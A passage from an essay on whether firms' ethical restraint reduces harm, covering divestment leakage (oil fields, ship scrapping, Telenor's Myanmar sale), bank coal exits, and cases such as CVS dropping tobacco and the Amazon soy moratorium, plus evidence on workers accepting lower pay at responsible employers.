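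Pollution did not fall after the sales, but the sellers talked more about their sustainability policies in calls with investors, received better environmental, social and governance ratings, and spent less on complying with regulations. They also earned higher returns when the plants they sold were dirtier. Duchin and colleagues note in a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, that most of these patterns appeared only in sales of polluting plants. The gains are therefore unlikely to come simply from selling any plant.

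The finding that pollution didn't fall is not evidence that the buyers ran the plants worse. But the sales should be compared with what the sellers would have done if they had kept the plants, because a sale moves a plant out of reach of the investors and customers who were pressing for change. If that pressure would have made the seller cut emissions by a fifth, a plant whose emissions stay level after the sale pollutes 25 percent more than it otherwise would have.

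Some oil fields seem to have become dirtier under new owners. The Environmental Defense Fund, in *As Oil Majors Take on Climate Goals*, analysed 3,000 oil and gas deals over five years. It found that deals moving assets away from companies with environmental commitments rose from 10 percent of transactions in 2018 to 15 percent in 2021. In every year, the largest share of deals moved assets from listed companies to private ones, which usually publish less about what they do.

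The Environmental Defense Fund also tracked four assets after they changed hands. One was the Umuechem oil field in Nigeria, which Trans-Niger Oil and Gas took over from Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni in January 2021. The new owner had private-equity backing and had made no climate commitments. The group reports that average weekly flaring, the burning of gas that comes up with the oil, then more than quadrupled. The three sellers could stop counting the field's emissions as their own, so the transfer could look like progress in their accounts.

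The Environmental Defense Fund campaigns on this issue, and one field can't show how often flaring rises after a sale. Flaring can also increase for other reasons, such as a fault in the equipment that captures the gas. The figures on commitments cover far more deals, but a company without a climate pledge may still operate its wells carefully. Together, this evidence shows that leakage can be severe, but not how severe it usually is.

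### Buyers who clean up

A new owner may also pollute less than the old one. *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?*, by the economist Aymeric Bellon, found that companies polluted less after private-equity buyouts if their potential liability for pollution was high, and more if it was low. Part of the evidence is that companies with private-equity owners increased their pollution after a change that reduced the risk of liability for projects on federal land. An earlier draft, which covered the oil and gas industry, estimated that private-equity ownership cut the use of toxic chemicals by 70 percent on average and carbon dioxide emissions by half.

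Bellon's result gives some reason to ask about a buyer's liabilities before its values. But the buyouts were between private owners, so the result doesn't show what happens when a listed company under public pressure sells to a private one, the kind of deal that worries the Environmental Defense Fund.

### Buyers who can't pay

Liability has little effect on an owner with no money. Suppose an old plant will earn another $30 million and then need a $20 million clean-up. A large company that expects to pay for the clean-up values the plant at $10 million. A company with no other assets may value it at nearly $30 million, because it can pay out the profits to its owners and go bankrupt when the bill arrives. Firms like this, which Shavell expected to take too little care, can therefore outbid careful buyers for old plants.

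Shipping companies have gone far in this direction. Guillaume Vuillemey, a finance professor at HEC Paris, examined 1,715 merchant ships that stopped operating between 2000 and 2019, according to The DCN, a shipping publication. In *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*, he describes how owners put each ship into its own subsidiary, separated its legal owner from the people who controlled it, and registered it in a country chosen for its lax rules (a "flag of convenience").

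If one company owns 40 ships worth $5 million each, the victims of a $50 million oil spill can claim against a fleet worth $200 million. If the company puts each ship in a separate subsidiary, the victims may be able to claim only against a subsidiary worth $5 million, insurance aside. In an article for ThePrint, an Indian news site, Vuillemey explains that the parent company can take out a subsidiary's income as it comes in and liquidate the subsidiary if it faces a large claim.

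Owners also avoid some responsibility for how workers break up a ship and what happens to its waste by using "last-voyage flags", which are registrations for the ship's final trip to the scrapyard. Owners have the least reason to be careful at this stage, because there are no future profits from the ship to lose. Vuillemey's tests indicate that avoiding responsibility was a dominant motive for these arrangements. Shipping companies carry more than 80 percent of world trade and compete globally, so an owner who pays for careful scrapping has to compete with others who don't.

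### When banks stop lending

A bank that refuses to finance coal can reduce harm only by making coal projects harder or more expensive to finance. If other lenders step in on the same terms, its refusal achieves nothing. Some theories of finance assume that borrowers can replace a lender about this easily.

Green and Vallee (2024), however, found in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* that when banks adopted policies of leaving coal, the companies that depended on them had trouble with financing and operations. These companies could replace only a limited amount of the lost funding through other lenders or other kinds of finance, and they became more likely to retire their coal power stations. The published version estimates that the policies reduced greenhouse-gas emissions from energy production by 620 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The draft had estimated about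 one billion tonnes, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Replacement was incomplete, perhaps partly because several banks withdrew. When one bank refuses, a borrower can choose from many others, but each further refusal leaves fewer willing lenders. Lenders may also hesitate to fund a plant that will need refinancing in ten years if they doubt that anyone will refinance it then.

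A narrower policy seems to have achieved less. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2022) studied banks that limited lending to companies engaged in mountaintop removal, a form of coal mining that has raised environmental concerns, and found that the limits led to no meaningful changes. A policy aimed at one mining method may affect too few lenders or too little of a company's borrowing to matter. Together, the two results suggest that refusing to lend can work but doesn't always.

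These findings apply to refusing new loans. When a bank sells its existing coal loans to another investor, the coal company still has the money it borrowed. Selling can discourage new coal projects only if it lowers what investors will pay for such loans, and so raises the cost of the next loan.

### Telenor in Myanmar

Telenor, a phone company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, started a network in Myanmar in 2014 and had about 18 million customers there by 2021. On 1 February 2021, the army overthrew the elected government and began arresting, torturing and killing its opponents. The army could use the network to find them. Telenor's records showed whom customers had called and where they had been, and interception equipment would let the authorities listen to calls as they happened.

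The most detailed account of how Telenor responded to the junta's demands is the *Final Statement* (2025) of the Norwegian National Contact Point, which handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The contact point found that after the coup Telenor met every request from the junta for historical customer data. Telenor received 153 requests for such data in 2021, up from 97 the year before, and each could cover several people. The company had also bought, installed and tested interception equipment but refused to activate it, citing sanctions and the danger to its customers.

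The military gave phone companies until 5 July 2021 to have interception fully working, according to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication. Three days later, Telenor announced it was selling the business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. Telenor put the price at $105 million, with $55 million payable over five years.

Telenor had considered returning its licence to the government or switching off the network at once. It called a sale "the least detrimental solution" for society, because 18 million people, as well as hospitals and banks, would stay connected and its staff would keep their jobs. It also argued that a sale would preserve an operator independent of the military.

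That last argument soon failed. The junta would approve the sale only if M1 brought in a local majority owner, and M1's partner was Shwe Byain Phyu, a Myanmar conglomerate with close ties to the military. Telenor acknowledged that this partner would end up with 80 percent of the company M1 had set up for the purchase. Telenor also said it had taken no part in M1's talks with the partner, and that outside consultants had found no current international sanctions against the partner or its owners.

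The sale closed on 25 March 2022, and the buyers received the customer records and the interception equipment. A later Telenor-funded study advised people to assume that interception was probably active on all four of the country's mobile networks. By Telenor's account, it never activated the equipment itself, so its refusal delayed interception on its network until more than eight months after the deadline. The delay had some value, since people were, in Telenor's impression, moving to encrypted services such as Signal.

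The sale's effect on access to stored records is less clear. Telenor was already complying with each of the junta's requests, so a new owner could hardly have complied more fully with any one of them. But a company allied with the military might give the junta access to all the records without waiting for requests. The contact point thought such an owner would probably support the authorities more actively and have no interest in protecting customers.

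Closing the network might not have been better than selling it. It would have cut off millions of people during a crisis, and the records would still have been in Myanmar. Telenor says it couldn't safely delete them because the data centre was in an area under martial law, where employees who erased data risked execution. It also thought the military would probably notice before they finished. In mediation, Telenor and the groups that complained about the sale agreed that every option it had considered carried severe risks.

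The contact point mainly criticized Telenor for always putting its employees' safety ahead of its customers', without weighing the two in each case. It also found that Telenor had no exit plan before the coup, although the authorities' demands had been growing. It said Telenor should have reassessed the sale thoroughly once the company knew about the local majority owner. The human rights assessment that Telenor gave the contact point covered abandoning the business and insolvency, but not selling the business as a going concern.

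Telenor (2025) rejected several of these conclusions. It argued that an employer can't give instructions that put its employees' lives at direct risk, and that the contact point had left out important facts because they were confidential. It also pointed out that, until 2022 or 2023, international standards did not formally call for exit plans before entry.

The police and the courts are now handling the dispute. *Norway announces investigations into telecom Telenor's work with Myanmar junta* (Greig, 2026) reports that Norwegian authorities searched Telenor's headquarters in September 2026 and announced two investigations. One will examine whether Telenor was complicit in crimes against humanity by handing over customer data before the sale. The other concerns sanctions, because the sale included surveillance equipment and police say Telenor lacked the foreign ministry's permission. Telenor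 says it had no real choice because its employees faced prison, torture or death if they disobeyed.

Customers are also suing Telenor. The lawsuit covers data linked to at least 1,253 phone numbers, according to *Telenor's role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar*, a case summary by SOMO, the Dutch research group that filed the original complaint. The lawsuit alleges that Telenor's subsidiary handed over the call logs of Zeya Thaw, a prominent opponent of the junta, shortly before the military arrested him, and that the military later executed him. A Norwegian court allowed the case to proceed as a class action in September 2026, and Telenor appealed in October.

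These allegations mostly concern what Telenor did before it left. They weaken the claim that customers were safe while a careful company owned the network. Staying to keep out a worse owner protects customers only if the firm can refuse to do what that owner would do. After the coup, Telenor managed to refuse interception but not the handover of stored records.

### Terms that reduce leakage

Leakage is most likely when the activity carries on, the next owner faces less pressure or lighter regulation, and someone other than the owner pays for the damage. Sellers and governments can change some of these conditions before the deal closes.

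Closing a plant is the most reliable way to stop the harm that comes from it. This works best when rivals would replace little of the plant's output and nobody depends on that output for something essential. A closed plant can still leave polluted ground, so someone must have the money to clean it up.

If the activity will continue, the seller can set conditions for the buyer. After studying oil and gas deals, the Environmental Defense Fund and Ceres, an environmental investor group, published principles for such sales. Under these principles, sellers should require buyers to continue existing plans to cut emissions, Holland (2023) reported for S&P Global. Telenor's contract with M1 contained no comparable terms on human rights, as far as the contact point could establish. M1 said it hoped to continue Telenor's human rights work, but only orally.

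Someone has to enforce the conditions of a sale after the seller has gone. One way is to hold back part of the price until the buyer has kept its promises. Telenor was already due to receive more than half of the sale price over five years, so in principle it could have tied those payments to the buyer's conduct. That would have had limited effect in Myanmar, because no contract could have released the new owner from the junta's orders. It might work better for a promise to reduce flaring, because satellites can check whether flaring has fallen and few governments would forbid the reduction.

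One remedy for buyers who can't pay for clean-up is a bond, a deposit that the buyer gets back only after cleaning up the site. In the earlier example, a $20 million bond reduces the plant's value to the company without assets from $30 million to $10 million, the same as its value to a careful buyer. With a $5 million bond, that company could still bid up to $25 million, because it could take the profits and abandon the deposit. Making the seller liable if the buyer defaults would have a similar effect, because a seller that might later have to pay $20 million has little reason to accept a high bid from a buyer with no money.

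Some evidence suggests that making a party with money share the liability helps. Bellon's *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* studies a 1996 American law that reduced lenders' liability for cleaning up property that borrowers had pledged as security. Firms whose lenders faced less liability polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7 percent. Their production and employment changed little, which suggests that the earlier liability had reduced pollution without reducing output much.

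In a staged handover, the seller transfers the business in steps and keeps some control until the buyer has shown it can run the business safely. The seller can also exclude the most dangerous parts from the sale. Telenor agreed to provide services to the business for six months after closing, but the stated aim was a smooth transition for customers, partners and employees. The buyer already had the records and the equipment by then.

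All of these terms make a business less valuable to a careless buyer, so a seller that insists on them may have to accept a lower price. They also take time, and a firm that has to leave in a hurry has little bargaining power. The contact point thought that while Myanmar still had an elected government, Telenor could have stored less customer data, taught customers about the risks and prepared evacuation plans for its staff. Telenor could no longer do most of these things by the time the junta set its conditions for the sale.

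## When one firm's restraint changed its industry

If rivals copy a firm's restraint, fewer of them are left to supply what it stops selling. A firm can prompt this by showing what restraint costs, because directors who fear that dropping a product would ruin their firm can look at a competitor that has dropped it. It may also change expectations, so that customers and staff start asking other firms why they still sell the product. One firm's restraint can then reinforce another's, as with the two clinics on fixed fees.

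A firm that controls a scarce input can change its industry without imitators, at least for a while, because others can't continue without what it supplies. When a firm already meets a higher standard, a government can more easily require that standard of everyone, which is one reason people watched safety frameworks spread among AI developers.

An example can also discourage. If the first firm loses more money than it expected, its rivals learn that too.

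### Cigarettes at CVS

Some retailers stopped selling tobacco before CVS, one of the two largest American pharmacy chains. In *Why California retailers stop selling tobacco products*, McDaniel and Malone (2011) studied seven pharmacies and grocery stores that had done so, in a state where about 40,000 retailers sold it. CVS got far more attention than these shops, which had attracted little, when it stopped selling tobacco in more than 7,800 stores on 3 September 2014, renamed itself CVS Health and began advertising to encourage smokers to quit. It expected to lose about $2 billion of its more than $120 billion in annual sales.

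The main estimate of what happened next comes from *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017), which CVS employees wrote and CVS funded. They followed households that recorded their shopping. Of those that had bought cigarettes only at CVS, 31 percent stopped buying them for at least six months, compared with 19 percent of those that had bought only elsewhere. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the CVS-only households were 38 percent more likely to stop. But there were only 185 of these households, and they were lighter smokers to begin with. Households that bought cigarettes both at CVS and elsewhere were no more likely to stop than other households.

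Polinski and colleagues also compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15 percent of the retail market with the three states in their data that had no CVS stores. They estimated that smokers in the 13 states bought 95 million fewer packs over eight months, which they described as a 1 percent reduction. Those two figures are inconsistent. Sales data quoted by Fortune (2019) imply that Americans bought between 12.6 and 14.6 billion packs a year in this period, so 95 million is about 1 percent of national sales over eight months. In 13 states with about two fifths of the population, it would be 2 or 3 percent.

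The larger figure, a fall of 95 million packs, is also hard to believe as an effect of CVS no longer selling cigarettes. Even if the whole $2 billion had been cigarettes at about $6 a pack, CVS would have sold only about 220 million packs nationwide in eight months. A fall of 95 million would mean that rivals replaced little more than half of those sales, although almost every petrol station sells cigarettes and most of the CVS-only households went on buying them. The bottom of the estimate's margin of error, 39 million packs, is more plausible and would mean that rivals replaced around 80 percent. Some of the fall may be due to the advertising campaign, or to differences between the 13 states and the three they were compared with.

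Survey evidence suggests a small effect too. *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020) compared counties that had many CVS stores with counties that had none. Over two years, attempts to quit rose by about 2 percent more in the counties with many stores. There was no clear effect in rural areas, and smokers were no less likely to smoke every day.

The other big chains didn't follow CVS in dropping cigarettes. Walmart, Walgreens and Rite Aid were all still selling them in 2017, according to AJMC's *CVS decision to stop tobacco sales reduced cigarette purchase*. Walgreens and Rite Aid still were in May 2019. Fortune put all American drugstores' cigarette sales at only about $1.6 billion, but both chains were losing sales outside the pharmacy counter and badly needed the customers cigarettes brought in. Research by Ali Goli and Pradeep Chintagunta, summarised in INFORMS's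 *New Research says Overall Sales of Other Products Drop by 4%* (2021), found that pharmacies that stopped selling tobacco lost about 4 percent of their other sales, whether they stopped by choice or by law. CVS's rivals may therefore have learned from its example that they would lose more than their cigarette sales if they stopped too.

Walgreens and Rite Aid raised their minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21 soon after the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) named both among retailers selling cigarettes to minors. The FDA is therefore a more likely cause of the change than CVS's example.

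### Drugs for executions

Drug companies had much less to lose by keeping their products out of executions, since prisons buy tiny quantities compared with hospitals. The first important refusal came in January 2011 from Hospira, the only American maker of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that most death-penalty states then used. Hospira had planned to make the drug in Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none would reach executioners. Hospira couldn't give one, so it stopped making the drug. Later that year the Danish company Lundbeck restricted sales of pentobarbital, the usual substitute.

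Other companies followed over the next five years. Pfizer, which had bought Hospira in 2015, announced in May 2016 that it would block the use of seven of its drugs in executions. Dyer (2016), in *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions*, reported that all 25 companies with FDA approval to make potential execution drugs had by then declared their opposition. Pfizer's decision got the most news coverage but probably had the least effect, because the company had never been known to supply drugs for an execution (The Intercept, *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs*, 2016).

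It is hard to tell how far these companies were copying each other, because they also faced pressure from European law and from shareholders. The European Union restricted exports of an execution sedative in 2011, according to DW's *Pfizer bans use of lethal injection drugs* (2016). The campaign group Reprieve credits one shareholder, New York State's pension fund, which had repeatedly raised concerns with Pfizer about botched executions.

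States that wanted to continue executions looked for other suppliers and methods. Most of the 32 death-penalty states made their drug sources secret, according to GBH's *Pfizer to stop selling drugs for use in lethal injections* (2016). Virginia's governor proposed hiring an unnamed pharmacy to mix the drugs, and the Death Penalty Information Center described some states' new sources as illegal. Associated Press' *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* (2016) listed the fallbacks states had enacted: the firing squad in Utah, nitrogen gas in Oklahoma and the electric chair in Tennessee.

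The shortage delayed executions. Ohio postponed all of its executions until at least 2017 because it couldn't get the drugs, according to Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*. Nationwide, executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016. But they had already halved from 98 in 1999, and juries were passing fewer death sentences, so the companies' restraint explains only part of the later fall. By 2025 the number was above 40 again. Alabama had begun using nitrogen in 2024, and Florida, which executed the most people in 2025, had kept its supply of drugs.

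Some of the substitute drugs were worse for prisoners. Arizona could not get pentobarbital, so in 2014 it executed Joseph Wood with a combination of drugs it had not used before. He took almost two hours and 15 doses to die. A company that opposes executions can still reasonably refuse to supply drugs for them. But if its aim is to reduce suffering, Wood's death counts against refusing, just as a switch to a more dangerous painkiller would count against withdrawing the original.

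### Face recognition for the police

In June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, three technology companies restricted face recognition within four days. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose face-recognition software. Amazon said on 10 June that it would bar police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft promised the next day not to sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed its use.

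The other two firms may have been quickly imitating IBM, whose letter probably made it harder for them to stay silent. But the protests were putting pressure on all three at once, and researchers had shown two years earlier that some commercial systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Three firms responding separately to the same events would have produced much the same sequence.

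The restrictions also cost the companies little revenue. IBM had little business to give up, Microsoft said it had no police customers for the technology in the United States, and Amazon had few known ones. Police forces mostly bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which kept selling to them. Clearview, which searches billions of photographs collected from the internet, said in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police. A promise by companies with a small share of the market could hardly have prevented that, and I know of no evidence that police used face recognition less because of the promise.

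The firms' later conduct was uneven. Amazon extended its pause for police departments indefinitely in 2021, but in early 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. IBM won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics system meant to include face matching for police and immigration officers. Microsoft held to its position and in 2024 also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. The national law Microsoft had asked for did not pass in those years, so the companies' example gave regulators little beyond the bans several cities had already adopted.

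### Soy from cleared rainforest

The Amazon soy moratorium began as a joint pledge. In May 2006 Greenpeace linked the American grain traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM to the destruction of the Brazilian rainforest. By July the two Brazilian trade associations whose members bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy had promised not to buy any grown on newly cleared land. The ban was meant to last two years, but they kept renewing it until 2016, then extended it indefinitely. The final version barred soy from land cleared after July 2008.

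Traders, campaigners and government agencies enforced the rule together. Each year they compared satellite maps of soy fields with official deforestation maps and listed the farms that broke the rule. Traders checked the list before buying.

Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, estimated the pledge's effect by combining three comparisons of deforestation: before and after 2006, on land suited to soy and land that wasn't, and in the Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, where the pledge didn't apply. Deforestation fell most on land suited to soy in the Amazon. They calculate that the pledge cut clearing there by 35 ± 16 percent and saved about 18,000 ± 9,000 square kilometres of forest in ten years.

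Government action explains much of the wider decline in clearing. The pledge accounts for only about a quarter of the fall in clearing on the Amazon's soy land between 2002 and 2016. It worked best on land that was both monitored and listed in the public property register, and had no detectable effect on land that was neither. The traders' threat not to buy therefore depended on public records of who had cleared which land.

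Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, acknowledge that the pledge may have pushed some deforestation into regions such as the Cerrado, though they still consider it the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy ever. The pledge was also fairly easy to keep at first, because farmers could expand onto at least 9.7 million hectares cleared before 2008. The Amazon's soy area more than tripled under the pledge.

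The soy moratorium collapsed because staying in it became more expensive. Farmers had long complained that the traders refused soy from land they had cleared legally, since Brazilian law lets owners in the Amazon clear a fifth of their property. Mato Grosso, the largest soy-producing state, passed a law, effective 1 January 2026, denying tax incentives to companies whose environmental standards went beyond the legal minimum. Four days later the vegetable-oil industry association, Abiove, announced that it was withdrawing, and Bunge, Cargill and the Brazilian trader Amaggi left with it, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). Companies could have stayed in individually and given up the tax incentives. By July, the pact's website no longer listed any companies, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's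 soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

Rausch and colleagues forecast that the pledge's end will add 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, with a margin of error of about half that. They mainly projected the earlier estimate forward. A branch of the conservation group WWF, which backed the pledge in court, helped to fund the forecast.

### When a joint pledge looks like a cartel

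The traders' second legal problem was competition law, which forbids rivals to agree on whom they will buy from because buyers who do so can also hold down the prices they pay. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, investigated whether the traders had acted as a cartel, and in 2025 it called the pact "anticompetitive" (de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026, *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium*).

Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received under the pledge and those in nearby regions outside it. That is evidence against price-fixing, but it doesn't address the complaint of farmers who had cleared land legally and found that nearly every large buyer refused their crop.

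A joint pledge by firms with nine tenths of the market leaves few others to replace them, but it is much more likely to worry a competition authority than a pledge by firms with a tenth. Firms can avoid this problem by deciding separately, as CVS and Pfizer did. In the soy trade, Rausch and colleagues expect that separate promises would split the market, with soy from newly cleared land going to less strict buyers. They propose, among other things, that the government publish a list of farms without recent deforestation, so that each trader could use the same list without having to agree on anything with its rivals.

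Brazil's Supreme Court removed the cartel threat to the Soy Moratorium on 12 August 2026 by upholding the pact and ordering the competition authority, CADE, to close its proceedings (Richter, 2026, *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*). Three judges would have left the question to CADE. The court also let states withhold tax incentives from companies that follow the pact. According to *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições* (Macia, 2026), the leading opinion was that companies may buy soy from whomever they like, but states need not reward them for it.

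Sá Pessoa (2026) reports in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* that Abiove welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense. This and the timing of the January withdrawal suggest that the tax penalty did more than the cartel inquiry to end the pledge. Weaker demand for deforestation-free soy may also have contributed. Europe, whose buyers had wanted the pledge, now takes less than 14 percent of Brazil's soy exports, according to a figure quoted in NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation*.

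### Whisky on television

American distillers kept a joint promise for much longer. They stopped advertising spirits on the radio in 1936, three years after Prohibition ended, and extended the ban to television in 1948. They had good reason to fear new laws if they appeared to be promoting liquor in people's homes.

But brewers and winemakers had made no such promise, and they advertised heavily. Between 1980 and the mid-1990s, Americans' consumption of spirits fell by roughly a third. The distillers could see their restraint helping competitors whose drinks contained the same alcohol. The ban had meanwhile lost the support of the broadcasters' own code, which had also excluded liquor advertisements. Broadcasters abandoned the whole code after losing a 1982 antitrust case over its limits on advertising time.

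In June 1996 Seagram, one of the largest distillers, advertised its Crown Royal whisky on a television station in Corpus Christi, Texas. President Clinton criticised the company, but no law prohibited the advertisement. In November the distillers' trade association dropped its voluntary ban on broadcast advertising. One member's defection ended 60 years of restraint in five months, probably because other members already doubted that the ban was worth keeping.

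The national networks kept refusing liquor advertisements. NBC agreed to take them in December 2001 but reversed its decision the following March under pressure from Congress and health groups. The networks, which controlled access to the audience, therefore held back longer than the distillers, although cable channels and local stations ran some of the advertisements.

It is hard to say how much harm followed. Americans drank about as much alcohol per head in 2000 as in 1996. Beer commercials had aired throughout the ban, so it may never have prevented much drinking, and its collapse may mostly have changed what people drank.

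### Why some examples spread

| Case | Position of those who held back | Cost of following | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Large pharmacy chain, small share of cigarette sales | High for struggling chains | Big rivals kept selling |
| Execution drugs | Sole American maker of one drug | Very low | All 25 approved makers objected, but states found substitutes |
| Face recognition | Famous firms, small share of police sales | Low for large firms, ruinous for specialists | Two large firms followed, specialists carried on |
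| Amazon soy | About 90 percent of the trade, acting together | Low until states withdrew tax incentives | Traders complied for years, then left |
| Liquor advertising | All the main distillers, but no brewers | Rising as spirits lost ground | The whole industry dropped the ban |

Market share explains better than visibility whether one firm's restraint changed its industry. The soy traders had enough of the market to make newly cleared land less valuable. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft together had too little to make police go without facial recognition. CVS and IBM were highly visible, but the firms that mattered most for the harm ignored their example.

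A single firm has power when it controls a bottleneck, but others then have a reason to find a way around it. Hospira's withdrawal caused years of trouble for executioners because no other company in the country made the drug, though it could not stop states from changing their method of execution. A bottleneck probably protects people for longer when the alternative takes years to build than when a legislature can quickly authorise it.

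Whether rivals follow a firm's restraint seems to depend mostly on what following would cost them. CVS could afford to give up tobacco, but Walgreens, whose shop sales were falling, might not have been able to. Pfizer and the other drug makers lost little by refusing to supply drugs for executions. Clearview had no business besides facial recognition. A firm that hopes to lead its industry should therefore ask what its most dependent rival would lose by following, and whether anything could reduce that loss.

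Five cases are too few to separate these influences, and they are not a fair sample. A firm whose rivals followed it is more likely to be remembered than one that gave up a product, lost the sales and changed nothing. Suppose 100 firms each give up a harmful product and rivals follow five of them. If historians record all five successes but only ten of the 95 failures, a third of the recorded cases will be successes, although the true rate is one in 20. The California grocers who dropped cigarettes before CVS are known mainly because two researchers searched for them.

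## Competition for workers who care what the firm does

Firms mostly copied a competitor's restraint when doing so cost them little, and their staff can change that cost. If some people will accept lower pay at a firm they approve of, harmful conduct raises a firm's wage bill, even when customers don't mind the harm.

Suppose the drug company needs 100 chemists. The area has 200 with the right skills, who could each earn $100,000 a year elsewhere and would rather not work on an addictive painkiller. The least reluctant would do it for an extra $200 a year, the next for $400, and so on up to $40,000. To hire 100, the company has to attract the hundredth, who wants an extra $20,000. If it pays them all the same, the drug adds $2 million a year to the wage bill, and the company would do better to drop the drug if the drug earned less than that.

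Staff preferences can also make a careful firm stricter. In the clinic example based on Dewatripont and Tirole's model, owners chose a strictness of 5 when each point cost them $1 per patient. If staff would accept 40 cents less pay per patient for each point of strictness, each point would cost owners 60 cents and they would choose 9.

Competition for staff strengthens this pressure, because it lets people leave. Suppose a chemist already works for the company when it starts selling the drug. She would give up $15,000 a year to avoid being involved, but moving to her only alternative, a distant job, would cost her the equivalent of $20,000 a year, so she stays without a raise. If a rival opens a laboratory nearby and the cost of switching falls to $5,000, the company has to pay her $10,000 more or lose her.

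### Matching people to missions

People who believe in their work may also try harder. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model an employer that can't observe effort and so pays a bonus when a project succeeds. Suppose success is worth $60,000 to the employer, and every $1,000 a worker stands to gain from success raises the chance of success by one percentage point. For a worker who cares only about money, the most profitable bonus is $30,000, which gives a 30 percent chance of success. For a worker who shares the employer's mission and values success at $20,000 for its own sake, the most profitable bonus is $20,000, which gives a 40 percent chance. The employer's expected gain after the bonus rises from $9,000 to $16,000.

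An employer with a mission still has to compete on pay. If profit-seeking firms bid the bonus up to the full $60,000, the employer must offer $40,000 to keep its motivated staff. Besley and Ghatak add that motivated workers are hard to recruit if they expect the employer to drift from its mission later, so the employer may need trustees to protect the mission.

In *Attracting responsible employees*, Brekke and Nyborg reach a conclusion almost opposite to Baumol's. In their model, workers with strong moral motivation shirk less and choose responsible firms. If output depends enough on effort that employers can't see, this can drive every irresponsible firm out of business, even when many workers have no moral motivation.

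How much this helps a real firm depends partly on wages' share of its costs. Suppose cleaner production adds 5 percent to a firm's unit cost, but its staff do 10 percent more work for the same wages. The firm can undercut a dirty rival if wages are four fifths of its costs, but not if they are a third.

### What job seekers will give up

Hedblom, Hickman and List (*Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, 2019) set up a real data-entry company to test whether a firm's charitable work attracts staff. They advertised in 12 American cities and studied more than 1,100 job seekers. They randomly offered the job seekers $11 or $15 an hour, and told some of them in four extra sentences that the company served charitable clients at cost. The higher wage raised the application rate by about 32 percent, and the four sentences raised it by about 24 percent. The message also attracted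 faster and more accurate workers. Using a model, the researchers estimated that each unit of work from these recruits cost about 25 percent less.

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, measured how much less pay workers would accept after reading about an employer's charitable giving. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for tiny paid tasks, 434 workers named the lowest payment they would take for a one-minute job. Those who had read the message asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the others, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Without the message, workers with perfect ratings asked for about 7 cents more than the rest, and the message removed most of that premium. On Elance, a site for larger freelance jobs, a similar message cut bids by 44 percent.

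These workers may not have been thinking of other people. Burbano's survey of the Mechanical Turk group suggests the workers took the message as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly, which would appeal to a selfish worker too. In addition, the employers in both experiments advertised their generosity, and a company can support charities while continuing to sell a harmful drug.

A firm's generosity can even make its staff behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2017) employed more than 3,000 people and found that 20 percent more of them shirked their main task when the employer advertised its social responsibility. They attribute this to moral licensing. The extra shirking would cancel some of the advantage that Brekke and Nyborg predict.

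Evidence from ordinary jobs suggests that workers tend to prefer responsible employers, some more strongly than others. Nyborg's (2014) review, *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, cites surveys and official records indicating that many employees will accept lower pay at a responsible firm. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2023), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, found that firms and sectors with better environmental ratings pay less, even to similar workers in the same occupation. *Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a Brazilian job platform in which job seekers on average preferred firms with good environmental and social practices. The preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. A bad reputation is therefore a greater risk for a firm that hires mainly graduates than for one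 that hires mainly warehouse staff.

### Pay for work that people think is wrong

In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) directly studied workers' avoidance of harmful employers, which is distinct from seeking out generous ones. They asked students and a broadly representative sample of Swiss adults how moral various industries were, then compared the answers with wages. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7 to 15 percent more, after adjusting for workers' experience and other characteristics. The estimate varied with the list of industries and who rated them.

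Banks and weapons makers may pay well for reasons unrelated to morals, so Schneider and colleagues also created labour markets in the laboratory. In one experiment, 240 people in groups of six bid for work as advisers. In some groups, the job was to recommend as the best choice an option that harmed the client and reduced a donation for malaria treatment. Wages in these groups averaged about 2.60 Swiss francs more than in groups with a harmless version of the job, where wages settled near 2.90 francs. The gap grew over 15 rounds.

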